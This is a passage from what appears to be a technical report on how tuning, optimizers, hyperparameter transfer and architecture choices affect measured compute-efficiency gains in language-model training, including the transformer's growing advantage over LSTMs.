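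Fedus and colleagues didn't test rotary encoding (the rotation of queries and keys). They found that relative attention lowered loss by 0.066 nats compared with the original sine and cosine encoding, more than any activation function did. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that rotary encoding makes training 44% more efficient than the original encoding. They measured this in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, and the comparison doesn't show whether rotary encoding is better than relative attention.

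The 2021 baseline already included normalization before each step. Lourie and colleagues retested this placement in 2026 and found that it works better than the original one as models grow.

Successful modifications tend to become part of the next baseline. The 2021 baseline already included earlier normalization and relative attention, and the 2026 baseline added SwiGLU and RMSNorm. Both retests therefore measured what new changes could add to a design that already included some of the best earlier ones. Even with high failure rates, the few modifications that succeeded could have produced a large total gain.

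## How tuning can create or hide an improvement in small models

The result of comparing two designs depends partly on how well each is tuned. If researchers tune a new design carefully but run the baseline on settings from an old paper, the new design can win without being better, and its lead disappears once someone tunes both. Melis and colleagues found this when they searched thoroughly for good LSTM settings. Researchers can also miss a good design by running it on settings that suit the baseline. The 2021 retest of transformer modifications could have missed improvements this way, because it kept hyperparameters fixed for nearly all variants.

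Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found both errors in research on optimizers. An optimizer isn't part of the architecture, but researchers judge new ones in the same way, by training small models and comparing losses. The baseline is usually an optimizer called AdamW, and many papers ran it with the learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only that learning rate, AdamW trained a model with 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. Papers had claimed a speed-up of about 2 for most of the rival optimizers. Kron, a newer optimizer, shows the opposite error. It works best with a weight decay (a slight shrinking of the weights at every step) of about 0.5, and a test at the conventional 0.1 would have missed its advantage over AdamW.

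A slightly wrong learning rate can cancel a real gain or produce a false one. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss changes the estimated compute by 40% when the scaling exponent is 0.05.

### Why small models need more tuning

Lourie and colleagues argue that the problem is worst in the smallest models. In over 3,800 runs, they trained transformers at seven sizes, from 4 to 268 million parameters, and drew the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and four other settings at random for each run. They fitted scaling laws to the best results at 4 to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions against the larger models.

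The accuracy of the scaling law depended on how many configurations the researchers tried at each model size. With 4, no law was visible, and with 16, the losses were still too noisy to fit one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but predicted larger models poorly. It became accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. A recognizable law appeared however the researchers counted parameters, and even when they left out the gradual lowering of the learning rate that normally ends a training run. Including that step, though, cut the squared error of the law's predictions by 98%.

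Based on figures from Lourie and colleagues, searching 256 configurations at each of the four smaller sizes takes about a third of the compute needed to train one billion-parameter model. Few researchers have searched this thoroughly. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work that traced the dispute between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams over model size and data partly to settings that should have changed with scale.

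Small models are harder to tune because fewer configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, counts the independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably affects the loss. Its estimated value fell from about two in the small models to about one in the larger ones.

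This number has a strong effect on the cost of a search. Near the best configuration, loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. Configurations within a gap g of the best loss therefore lie within a distance proportional to √g, and in γ dimensions they fill a share of the search space proportional to g^(γ/2). A random search with M runs will typically hit a region that fills about 1/M of the space, so the remaining gap shrinks as

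g ∝ M^(−2/γ).

If 100 runs are enough when γ is 2, about 14 are enough when γ is 1, and about 860 when γ is 3. The calculation ignores random variation between runs with the same settings.

The number of runs needed also depends on the range of the search. Lourie and colleagues let the learning rate vary by a factor of 10,000, and researchers who start from a narrower, sensible range should need fewer runs. But a configuration within 0.1 bits per character of the best isn't good enough for comparing designs. At roughly four characters per token, that margin is nearly 0.3 nats per token, whereas under Gundlach and colleagues' scaling law, a twofold compute gain changes the loss by no more than about 0.2 nats at any of these sizes. So a large model that is easy to tune roughly may still be hard to tune well enough to reveal a modest gain.

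### Pre-norm against post-norm

Lourie and colleagues revisited the placement of normalization as a test case. Each attention or feed-forward step in a transformer adds its output to a running signal that passes through the whole network. Post-norm, the original arrangement, normalizes this signal after every addition. Pre-norm normalizes only the input to each step and leaves the running signal unnormalized. A 2019 study by Nguyen and Salazar found pre-norm better in most settings, but post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. The field settled on pre-norm only after a theoretical analysis in 2020 showed that it gives better error signals at the start of training.

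Lourie and colleagues tried 128 pre-norm configurations at each of three sizes (4, 34 and 134 million parameters). They varied the number of layers and attention heads as well as the training settings. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried over 500 configurations at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. Pre-norm scaled better over this range. Post-norm also remained hard to tune at larger sizes, where many runs still ended with a clearly worse loss than the best ones.

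Beyond the tested sizes, the predicted winner depends on whether the two designs are fitted with the same irreducible loss, E. With a separate E for each design, the fitted curves cross and post-norm eventually wins, but with a shared E, pre-norm stays ahead and its lead grows with compute. Both versions predicted the losses at 134 million parameters about equally well, so the data don't show which is right. Lourie and colleagues favour pre-norm, partly because it does better at the tested sizes and partly because post-norm was harder to tune throughout. A shared E is the more natural assumption, but the conclusion about large models then depends on that assumption as much as on the measurements.

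The test has two other weaknesses. The researchers already knew which design had won in practice, so their prediction wasn't blind. And although post-norm was the harder design to tune, they tried only a quarter as many configurations at 134 million parameters as at 34 million. If the search missed post-norm's best settings at the largest size, post-norm would seem to scale worse than it does. Lourie and colleagues say more tuning could probably improve post-norm's scaling law.

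### Whether better tuning is enough

Lourie and colleagues argue more broadly that small experiments fail because they are badly tuned, not because they are small. On this view, a laboratory that tunes thoroughly at small sizes should find the better design, and scaling it up should then be easy because larger models are less sensitive to their settings. If they are right, many improvements that seemed to fail at scale were never improvements at any size, and some rejected designs should be tested again.

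Their experiments are good evidence that poor tuning can hide a regular trend, but much weaker evidence that a well-tuned small test predicts how large models behave. The largest model had 268 million parameters and used roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less compute than Chinchilla. The researchers warn against extrapolating far from the data. Their one comparison of architectures was between two versions of the same transformer, so it provides little evidence about designs that differ more.

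The method also works only for changes to the model, because loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different data. Lourie and colleagues add that sensitivity might change differently with size if the settings were scaled by other rules.

### Speed-ups over AdamW

Wen and colleagues tested the claim more rigorously by tuning every optimizer they compared and training models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. AdamW sets the size of each parameter's next adjustment using recent averages of that parameter's error signal and of the signal's square. Several newer optimizers, including Muon, Soap and Kron, instead treat the weights in a layer as a matrix. Muon, for example, reshapes each update so that it is about equally strong in every direction of the matrix.

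Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, training models on one to eight times the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. For each optimizer, they started from settings close to those in its original paper and changed one hyperparameter at a time, keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. Full searches took too much compute for larger models, so they fitted formulas to predict the best settings from model size and the amount of data. They checked the AdamW formula with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

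Against this stronger baseline, the highest speed-up was about 1.4, meaning that AdamW would need about 1.4 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. Sophia, an optimizer with a claimed speed-up of 2, had no significant advantage in models below half a billion parameters. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data. With full shuffling, AdamW works best at a much higher learning rate. Loss curves also sometimes crossed as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so the optimizer with the lower loss partway through could finish with the higher one.

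Fair tuning removed most of the claimed gains, and the remaining gains shrank as models grew. The matrix-based optimizers were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smaller models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon's average benchmark score was 66.98, no better than AdamW's 67.15. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

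If Wen and colleagues tuned Muon equally well at 1.2 billion parameters and in the small models, poor tuning of the small models can't explain why Muon's gain faded. But they ran the full search at the larger size only for AdamW, and took Muon's settings from the formula without the same check.

Other comparisons have ranked optimizers differently. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues placed Muon behind Mars, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter separately. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to smaller batches and to learning rates that Semenov's team had carried over from smaller models. Light tuning also hurts some optimizers more than others. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a benchmark of small models, found that the expected performance loss from using a single randomly chosen configuration was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. Giving both the same small tuning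 budget would therefore favour AdamW.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A thorough search for the best settings costs too much in a large model, so laboratories need a rule for converting the settings of a small model to a large one. *YuLan-Mini* (2024) describes a language model whose developers chose their settings on a 50-million-parameter version and found that training was still unstable at the target size. They then adopted maximal update parametrization, or μP, a set of rules for changing the initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider.

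μP is designed so that one training step changes each layer's output by the same amount at every width. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of its d inputs, where d is the width. The initial weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √d. Initial weights of typical size 1/√d therefore keep the output about the same size at every width. The changes that training makes to the weights line up with the inputs, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. Adam, the method underlying AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, so the output changes by about η × d. To keep that change constant, η has to be proportional to 1/d, so a network eight times as wide needs one eighth of the learning rate in its hidden layers. Qiu and colleagues derived the corresponding rule for Muon, which already limits the strength of its updates, and found that the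 learning rate for the hidden layers should stay the same at every width.

With these rules, researchers can tune a small model and calculate the settings for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced the method. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the original experiments transferred settings from a model with 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

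However, the theory behind μP describes networks that become infinitely wide while the number of training steps stays fixed. Real networks have limited width, and larger ones usually train for longer. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that μP's benefit appears mainly early in training and lasts longer only if researchers also adjust the weight decay. *Towards Guided Descent* notes that batch size, training length and architectural choices may not carry over at all. μP also still requires a thorough search in the small model. Standard μP relies on a random search over many runs, according to *u-μP* (2024), which proposes a variant meant to make that search easier.

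Evidence from very large models is also hard to get, because confirming that a setting is still the best takes many large runs. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) notes that the original experiments checked this mostly at smaller sizes. Qiu and colleagues recommend further checks when the width changes by more than a factor of 10.

A rule for adjusting settings as models grow may suit the baseline but not a new design. Qiu and colleagues argue that this explains why the newer optimizers' gains seemed to shrink in larger models. They tuned each optimizer thoroughly at 190 million parameters, then trained models of up to 1.4 billion, using μP to set the learning rate and making the weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as compute-efficient as AdamW at every size, not counting the optimizers' own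 computation, which is small in a good implementation. When the settings were kept the same as the models grew, the gains quickly disappeared. Another rule, which divides both the learning rate and the weight decay by the width, works well for AdamW, but with it Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters. Doubling or halving the settings from the better rule never improved the larger models, so those settings were probably close to the best.

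A plausible but unsuitable rule removed almost all of a 1.4-fold gain, which is evidence against the idea that scaling up is the easy part. The effect is not always so severe. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) reports that Muon's best learning rate shifts more with width than Adam's, but that the loss near the optimum is flat enough for a transferred setting to remain nearly optimal.

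Qiu and colleagues haven't fully explained the earlier result either, because Wen and colleagues did adjust their settings with size, and the two teams used different data and batch sizes. Weight decay may account for part of the difference between their results. Wen and colleagues treated the learning rate as the only Muon setting that had to change with scale, whereas Qiu and colleagues found that scaling the weight decay correctly also mattered.

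Later work by members of the first team also points to weight decay. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe Hyperball, a method that replaces weight decay by fixing the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update. They explain that an update of a given size changes a matrix's direction less as the matrix grows, so weight decay indirectly controls how fast the network learns by keeping the matrix small. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay was again about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. With Hyperball it was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast, and the gain grew with longer training.

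Some of this gain may come from Hyperball rather than Muon. On a public benchmark with a fixed model and dataset, adding Hyperball to Adam reduced the number of steps from 5,625 to 4,875 and lowered the loss. Muon took 3,325 steps with or without Hyperball, and its loss barely changed. Comparing Muon with Hyperball to AdamW without it therefore overstates Muon's advantage. Wen and colleagues also report two runs with 8 billion parameters, in which Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. They chose the settings for both runs by hand, which could produce arbitrary rankings according to the 2025 study.

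## Improvements that shrink as models grow

A design can beat a well-tuned baseline in small models and still lose its advantage in large ones. Muon may be an example, since its gain over AdamW shrank under one rule for scaling the settings but held steady under another. For architectures, *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test. Several of these researchers had worked on the 2021 retest of transformer modifications, and this time they trained the same designs at several sizes.

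### Eleven alternatives at five sizes

The baseline was again a transformer with an encoder and a decoder. Its five versions, from tiny to XL, had 16 million, 60 million, 223 million, 738 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The team compared it with eleven other designs, most of which were also in the retest. Those that were not included ALBERT, which uses one set of parameters for all its layers, and the Performer, which replaces standard attention with a form of linear attention. Lightweight convolutions replace attention with a weighted sum over nearby tokens, and dynamic convolutions recompute those weights at each position. The MLP-Mixer uses learned weights that do not depend on the text to combine positions in the encoder.

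All the models used the same codebase and web text and trained for about 524,000 steps. The larger models therefore trained on no more text than the small ones, so the experiment tests the effect of model size alone, not of increasing size and data together as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend.

The table gives the transformer's loss in nats and, below it, how much lower each other design's loss is at the same nominal size. A negative number means the design's loss is higher.

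| Design | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (loss) | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| GeGLU activation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| Evolved Transformer | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Dynamic convolutions | 0.01 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.21 | – |
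| Lightweight convolutions | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| Funnel Transformer | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Universal Transformer | −0.26 | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.06 | – |
| Performer | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.48 | −0.55 | – |
| ALBERT | – | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.59 | – |

The ranking of architectures changes with model size. The Switch Transformer goes from first place to well behind the baseline, and GeGLU's lead disappears at the XL size. The Evolved Transformer and dynamic convolutions start about level with the baseline and then fall behind it. Only the mixture of softmaxes beats the baseline at every size.

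Tay and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each design's loss against compute and compared the slopes. The transformer had the steepest, at 0.54. GeGLU had 0.49, the mixture of softmaxes 0.43, lightweight convolutions 0.32, the Performer 0.25, the Switch Transformer 0.23 and ALBERT 0.08. They concluded that the plain transformer scales best even though it is not the best design at any particular size.

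### A smaller lead in loss can be a larger gain

That conclusion needs care, because a straight line fitted to the total loss ignores the irreducible part, E. Under the scaling law L = E + a·C^(−α), the loss falls at a rate of α(L − E) for each unit of ln C. A design with a constant compute-equivalent gain has a lower L at every compute budget, so its slope should be shallower.

Measured in compute, the Switch Transformer's gain over the ordinary transformer grew from the tiny size to the large one, even as its lead in loss shrank from 0.46 to 0.05 nats. The base Switch Transformer reached a loss of 1.66 with 1.1 times the operations of the base ordinary transformer. The ordinary transformer would need about 2.0 times its base operations to reach that loss, by interpolation between its base and large versions, so the gain is 1.8. The same calculation gives gains of about 1.2 at tiny, 1.6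 at small and 1.9 at large. At XL the gain drops to 0.7, but the researchers warn that they scaled their largest Switch model poorly and that readers should not take it as representative. Tian and colleagues later found that the gain from mixtures of experts rises with compute, and that finding fits the first four sizes much better than the fitted slope does.

GeGLU's gain, calculated in the same way, was between 1.2 and 1.4 at the first four sizes and about 1.0 at XL. The apparent decline therefore depends on one XL run, and after fine-tuning, that model scored 82.9 on SuperGLUE, compared with 81.5 for the XL transformer. These conversions are rough, since the losses have only two decimal places and the operation counts at XL look too low for models with four times the parameters of the large ones, but they are enough to show that GeGLU is a poor example of a gain that disappears with scale.

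The lightweight convolutions are a better example. At the small size, a transformer matched their loss with about 0.8 times their compute, and at XL it needed only about 0.15 times. The study gives stronger evidence that restrictive designs fall further behind as models grow than it does that good modifications lose their advantage.

### Pretraining loss and fine-tuned performance

Models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities if they trained on the same data, but the evidence for this came from variants of one architecture. Tay and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage. Their models often scored very differently despite having equal losses. The XL Funnel Transformer and the large ordinary transformer both had a loss of 1.61, but the Funnel Transformer scored 68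 on SuperGLUE and the ordinary one scored 78.

Some designs got worse at downstream tasks as they grew. From small to XL, the MLP-Mixer's loss improved from 2.15 to 1.61 while its GLUE score fell from 65 to 57. ALBERT's SQuAD score fell from 77 at small to 27 at large. The researchers point out that SuperGLUE tasks generally require the encoder to relate separate pieces of text, which attention does easily and convolutions do not. A model can predict missing words well from the words nearby without being able to relate separate pieces of text.

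Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to fine-tuned performance even when the architecture stays the same and only its shape changes. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Scale Efficiently*, trained over 200 transformers of different depths and widths. Pretraining loss depended mostly on size and hardly on shape, as Kaplan and colleagues had found, but fine-tuned performance depended on both. A very wide model with 12 layers had a lower pretraining loss than a narrower one with 32, but scored 76.5 on SuperGLUE against the narrower model's 79.9. The small transformer, when deepened to 24 layers, had 13% fewer parameters than the base model and a loss 0.03 nats higher, but scored 1.3 points higher on SuperGLUE.

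A difference of 1.3 points is hard to interpret, though. The base transformer has the same pretraining loss in both papers but scores 69.8 on SuperGLUE in the first and 74.0 in the second, so fine-tuning details can matter more than the shape of the model. The Funnel Transformer's ten-point deficit is much harder to explain this way.

The benefit of extra layers diminished as the researchers added more, and had mostly run out at 32 to 36 layers. They also found that the same change of shape had different effects on small, base and large models, and warned that a rule found at a small size may not work at a larger one. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) reports more encouraging results for pretraining loss. The loss follows a consistent U-shaped curve across model sizes when researchers vary the network's width relative to the square root of its parameter count, and a similar curve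 when they vary the ratio of feed-forward to attention parameters. Researchers can apparently use small models to find a good shape for pretraining, even if small models are a worse guide to the best shape for fine-tuning. Because of such discrepancies, Zhao and colleagues judged their 2026 retest by benchmark accuracy instead of loss.

### Assumptions that data can replace

A gain can fade for several reasons, and they leave different traces. One is that the design contains an assumption about language that a model would otherwise learn from data. Suppose the assumption saves the model D₀ tokens of training. With D tokens, the new design then matches a baseline trained on D + D₀, so its gain in data is

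1 + D₀/D.

If D₀ is a billion tokens, the gain is 2 at a billion tokens, 1.1 at ten billion and 1.001 at a trillion. The assumption is still correct and still saves a billion tokens, but that is a negligible share of a trillion. A constant gain doesn't shrink this way because it multiplies the data or compute instead of adding a fixed amount.

Convolutions contain an assumption of this kind, that nearby words matter most. This is roughly right for language, and building it in means a small network doesn't have to learn it. In the 2022 results, the three designs with convolutions (lightweight, dynamic and Evolved) were within 0.03 nats of the transformer at the tiny size but clearly behind at the largest size tested. Every model saw the same text, so more data cannot be the cause in this experiment. Larger transformers probably learned more from the same text, while the convolutions' limited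 reach began to hurt their performance.

Data filtering gives a clearer example, though it is not an architectural change. Filtering removes text that someone has judged to be poor. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, this helps when compute is scarce, but the benefit declines as compute grows, until a large enough model does better when trained on all the text.

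### Savings that limit capacity

Other designs save parameters or computation by giving up something that a larger model could have used. ALBERT is the clearest example. Its large version performed 92% as many operations as the large transformer but had only 34 million parameters, about 5% as many. Between the small and large versions, the transformer's loss fell by 0.41 nats, while ALBERT's fell by 0.16. ALBERT's extra computation reused the same few parameters, which had little room to store what the model might have learned. Its deficit may exaggerate the effect, because this version also shared parameters between the encoder and the decoder.

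The Universal Transformer supports the same explanation. When Tay and colleagues made it repeat its layer more often, it used more compute but did not improve. They then widened its feed-forward network to more than ten times the base version's width, which added parameters, and its deficit shrank from 0.16 to 0.06 nats.

Sharing layers can still make sense when storage is scarce. *Parameter Golf* (2026) analyses submissions to a challenge in which the whole model had to fit into 16 megabytes. Reusing layers, which 405 submissions did, brought a modest gain, but each extra loop required an additional forward pass. The technique is less suited to a laboratory with plenty of memory and little compute, because it saves memory by using more compute.

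The Performer, which reduces the computation needed for attention, had a higher loss than the transformer at every size, so it isn't strictly an example of a lost gain. At the tiny size, it was hardly faster than the transformer. From the small size to the large one, the gap in loss grew from 0.42 to 0.55 nats, while its speed advantage shrank from 1.7 times as many training steps per second to 1.2 times. Wider networks spend a smaller share of their computation on comparing tokens, so for texts of the same length, the Performer saves a smaller share of the total. This result is weak evidence about newer designs whose computation grows in proportion to text length. According to *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, some of these designs reach a lower loss than transformers for the same compute.

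### Fixes for problems that go away

Some techniques fix a problem that occurs only in small-scale training. Dropout randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its examples. Melis and colleagues relied on it for their strong LSTM results because their datasets were small and the models trained on each example many times.

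Gundlach and colleagues tried the same recipe on a large body of web text. They trained a small LSTM with and without dropout, tuning the learning rate in each case, and got a loss of 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without. With so much fresh text, the model was unlikely to memorize it, so dropout only made learning harder. A researcher who saw dropout help on Penn Treebank and then used it here would have made the model much worse.

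The dataset changed size here, not the model. Larger models usually train on more text, so the effects of data size and model size are easy to confuse, but they lead to different predictions. A laboratory that ran out of new text and had to repeat its data many times might find dropout useful again, however large its model.

### Overlapping gains

A modification can also lose its value because the baseline changes. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the four parts they had tested by the gain from replacing an LSTM with an early transformer, and got 21.7x. The modern transformer's actual gain over the LSTM, at the same loss, was 7.9x.

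Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the four newer parts. Multiplying their separate gains already gives a figure that is too high by a factor of 2.7. The separate gains were 1.87 for moving the normalization before each step, 1.44 for rotary encoding, 1.17 for SwiGLU and 1.09 for RMSNorm. The learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

The parts may do the same job, so that once one is in place, the next has less to add. If so, a gain measured on an old baseline would overstate what the part contributes to a modern one. Suppose two changes both stabilize training, and each halves the compute required when used on its own. If either one removes most of the instability, using both might cut compute by a factor of 2.2 instead of 4.

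The ablations, which removed one part at a time from a modern transformer, suggest that the parts depend on each other. Multiplying their separate gains overestimated the combined gain. If the parts were substitutes, the product would have underestimated it, because removing one part would do little harm while the others could make up for it. The researchers compare the effect to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T.

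Both kinds of overlap seem to occur. The 2021 retest found that SwiGLU's lead was larger on the older of two baselines, while the mixture of experts' lead was larger on the newer one. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of dependence. Two adjustments, gated attention and a much smaller numerical constant, left the loss essentially unchanged with ordinary initial weights but markedly increased the gain from smaller ones. Testing the adjustments alone would have missed this benefit. With both kinds of overlap, multiplying published gains can misestimate total progress by a factor of several.

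### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) gives a more general reason to expect the benefits of clever designs to fade. In *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on seventy years of AI research, he observes that compute keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. With fixed compute, the way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge. This helps for a while, but then the improvement levels off, and a more general method that can use more compute overtakes the system. Sutton's examples include deep search beating chess programs based on human understanding of the game, and statistical methods beating speech recognition systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

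In *Stanford CS25*, a 2024 lecture he gave while at OpenAI, Chung applied the argument to neural network architecture. He drew two curves of performance against compute. The design with more built-in structure starts higher and levels off, while the one with less starts lower and eventually passes it. He concluded that each level of compute has a best amount of structure, and that researchers should remove some of it as compute grows. The least structured design isn't always the right choice, because it might need more compute than anyone has. He said researchers rarely remove structure, because adding a component can lead to a publication and removing one usually can't. One of his examples was BERT, a 2018 model that gave up generating text to do better at classifying it. That restriction was useful while the field competed on GLUE, but it made the design unsuitable once people wanted models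 that write.

Chung sketched the curves rather than plotting them from data, and he co-authored both the 2021 retest and the 2022 scaling study, so his lecture is not independent support for their results. The argument is hard to apply in advance because nobody has a measure of how much structure a design contains. Sutton named convolution among the few general ideas that modern computer vision had kept, but in the language experiments it was the restrictive assumption that failed to scale. A mixture of experts adds a router and a division into experts, which looks like more structure, yet its gain seems to grow with scale. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* gives narrower advice that is easier to use. It advises against using a design that drastically changes attention in an expensive run, but says that assumptions suited to little compute are fine for people who will only train small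 models.

### Gains that held

The benefits of many modifications have not shrunk over the range of scales researchers tested. For example, the benefit of small initial weights persisted as models grew, and *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* reports a gain of about 79% in effective model size. Small initial weights also raised several benchmark scores by more than four percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters.

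The mixture of softmaxes kept a lead of 0.04 to 0.05 nats over the transformer from the small size to XL, but it is uncertain whether the design saves compute. At the sizes where the comparison is possible, the transformer would need roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as much compute to close the gap. In the 2021 retest, the design used 1.5 times the transformer's compute, which would cancel the gain. In the 2022 study, it used almost no extra compute up to the large size, and about 1.8 times the transformer's compute at XL.

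Gundlach and colleagues tested most directly whether the gain stays constant as models grow. They compared their modern transformer with the early version, which had all four parts reverted, at sizes from 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The scaling exponents were 0.093 and 0.089, which they regard as practically the same. They also found little difference in scaling between AdamW and plain gradient descent, an older, simpler optimizer, although the gradient descent runs were unstable.

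Even exponents that close imply, by the formula for f(C), that the modern design's gain grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. Chen and colleagues reported almost the same rate as evidence of growing gains. The test also covered the four parts only as a group, so the combined exponent could look just as stable if, for instance, the gain from rotary encoding were growing while the gain from SwiGLU shrank.

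## Why the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, whereas changes to the transformer since 2017 have given a nearly constant gain. In very small models, an LSTM needs about eight times the transformer's compute to reach the same loss. If the measured trend continues, an LSTM would have needed several hundred times as much at the scale of the large models of 2023. The most likely reason is that an LSTM makes poor use of text from much earlier in its input, and larger models benefit more from such text.

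### Early and late in the text

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in stretches of 1,024 tokens. For models with the same number of parameters, they compared both the average loss and the loss at each position in a stretch. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the beginning but worse on later ones. Near the beginning, a model has almost no earlier text to use, so the LSTM's weakness seems to lie in how it uses earlier text.

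The transformer's advantage may have grown because of how the two designs store earlier text. An LSTM has a fixed-length state, which its gates multiply at every token. A gate that keeps 99% of a number at each token leaves 37% of it after 100 tokens but only 0.004% after 1,000. A gate that keeps 99.9% leaves 37% after 1,000 tokens, but a number that retains more old text has less room for new text. A transformer's store grows with the text because it holds a separate key and value for every position, so the model can access a token 1,000 positions back as directly as the previous one.

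This could also explain why the gap widens with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer learns short-range patterns first and longer-range ones later in training, and that the loss falls more steeply with token position in larger models, which suggests that larger models use the context better. A small model after a short training run relies mostly on the last few words, which an LSTM uses nearly as well. More of what a larger model still has to learn depends on earlier words. This explanation is an inference from their results, though, because they didn't measure how the gap between the two designs changes with compute.

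Comparing models by parameter count can also mislead. The same researchers found that transformers that reuse their layers did slightly better than ordinary transformers with equal parameters, but slightly worse with equal compute. The LSTM comparison is probably less distorted, because an LSTM uses each weight in its recurrent network about once per token, much like an ordinary transformer. But the comparison still doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain.

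The transformer's faster, parallel training is a separate advantage, which FLOP counts leave out.

### Measuring the gain in compute

Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers and LSTMs by compute, measured in FLOP. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a large collection of web text. The LSTMs followed a strong 2017 recipe from Melis and colleagues, except for their initial weights and a few details such as dropout. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would end before its most efficient point. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

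The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They tried eight rates at each of 11 widths, in short runs that used 5% of the recommended number of tokens, and fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best rate for each width. They then fitted a rule for how the best rate changes with model size and used that rule to set the rate in the full runs. They kept the other settings fixed.

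For each design, a scaling law was fitted to the lowest loss that any model had reached at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one, so most of the increase came between the LSTM and the early transformer.

The growing gain follows from these exponents. Call the reducible loss r. To reach it, the LSTM needs compute proportional to r^(−1/0.067), and the modern transformer needs compute proportional to r^(−1/0.093). The ratio of the two is proportional to

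r^(−4.2).

At a loss of 5.3, r is 3.4 and the gain is 7.9. At a loss of 4.4, r is 2.5, so the gain should be (3.4/2.5)^4.2, or about 3.6, times as large. Gundlach and colleagues report a gain of 29 at that loss, 3.7 times as large. Both gains come from the fitted laws, but the individual training curves give 5.9 instead of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, so the smaller gain is itself uncertain by about a third.

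The fits give a gain of about 77-fold when extended to the compute of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. A 2024 Epoch AI study by Ho and colleagues used the published results of many language models to estimate a similar gain of about 60-fold for the same transition. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated gain rises to 352-fold at the compute of 2023. Their total gain since 2012 reaches 3,360-fold once they include a better balance between model size and data, the mixture of experts and several smaller changes.

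The first version of their paper, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930 for the same period. Much of the commentary still quotes its figures. Forethought, for example, uses a gain of 91 over the LSTM at 2017 compute and a total of 21,400 by 2025. The revision weakened one of the paper's claims because it leaves more progress unexplained. Ho and colleagues estimated all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000. The first version left a factor of about 3 unexplained, and the current one leaves more than 6.

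### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

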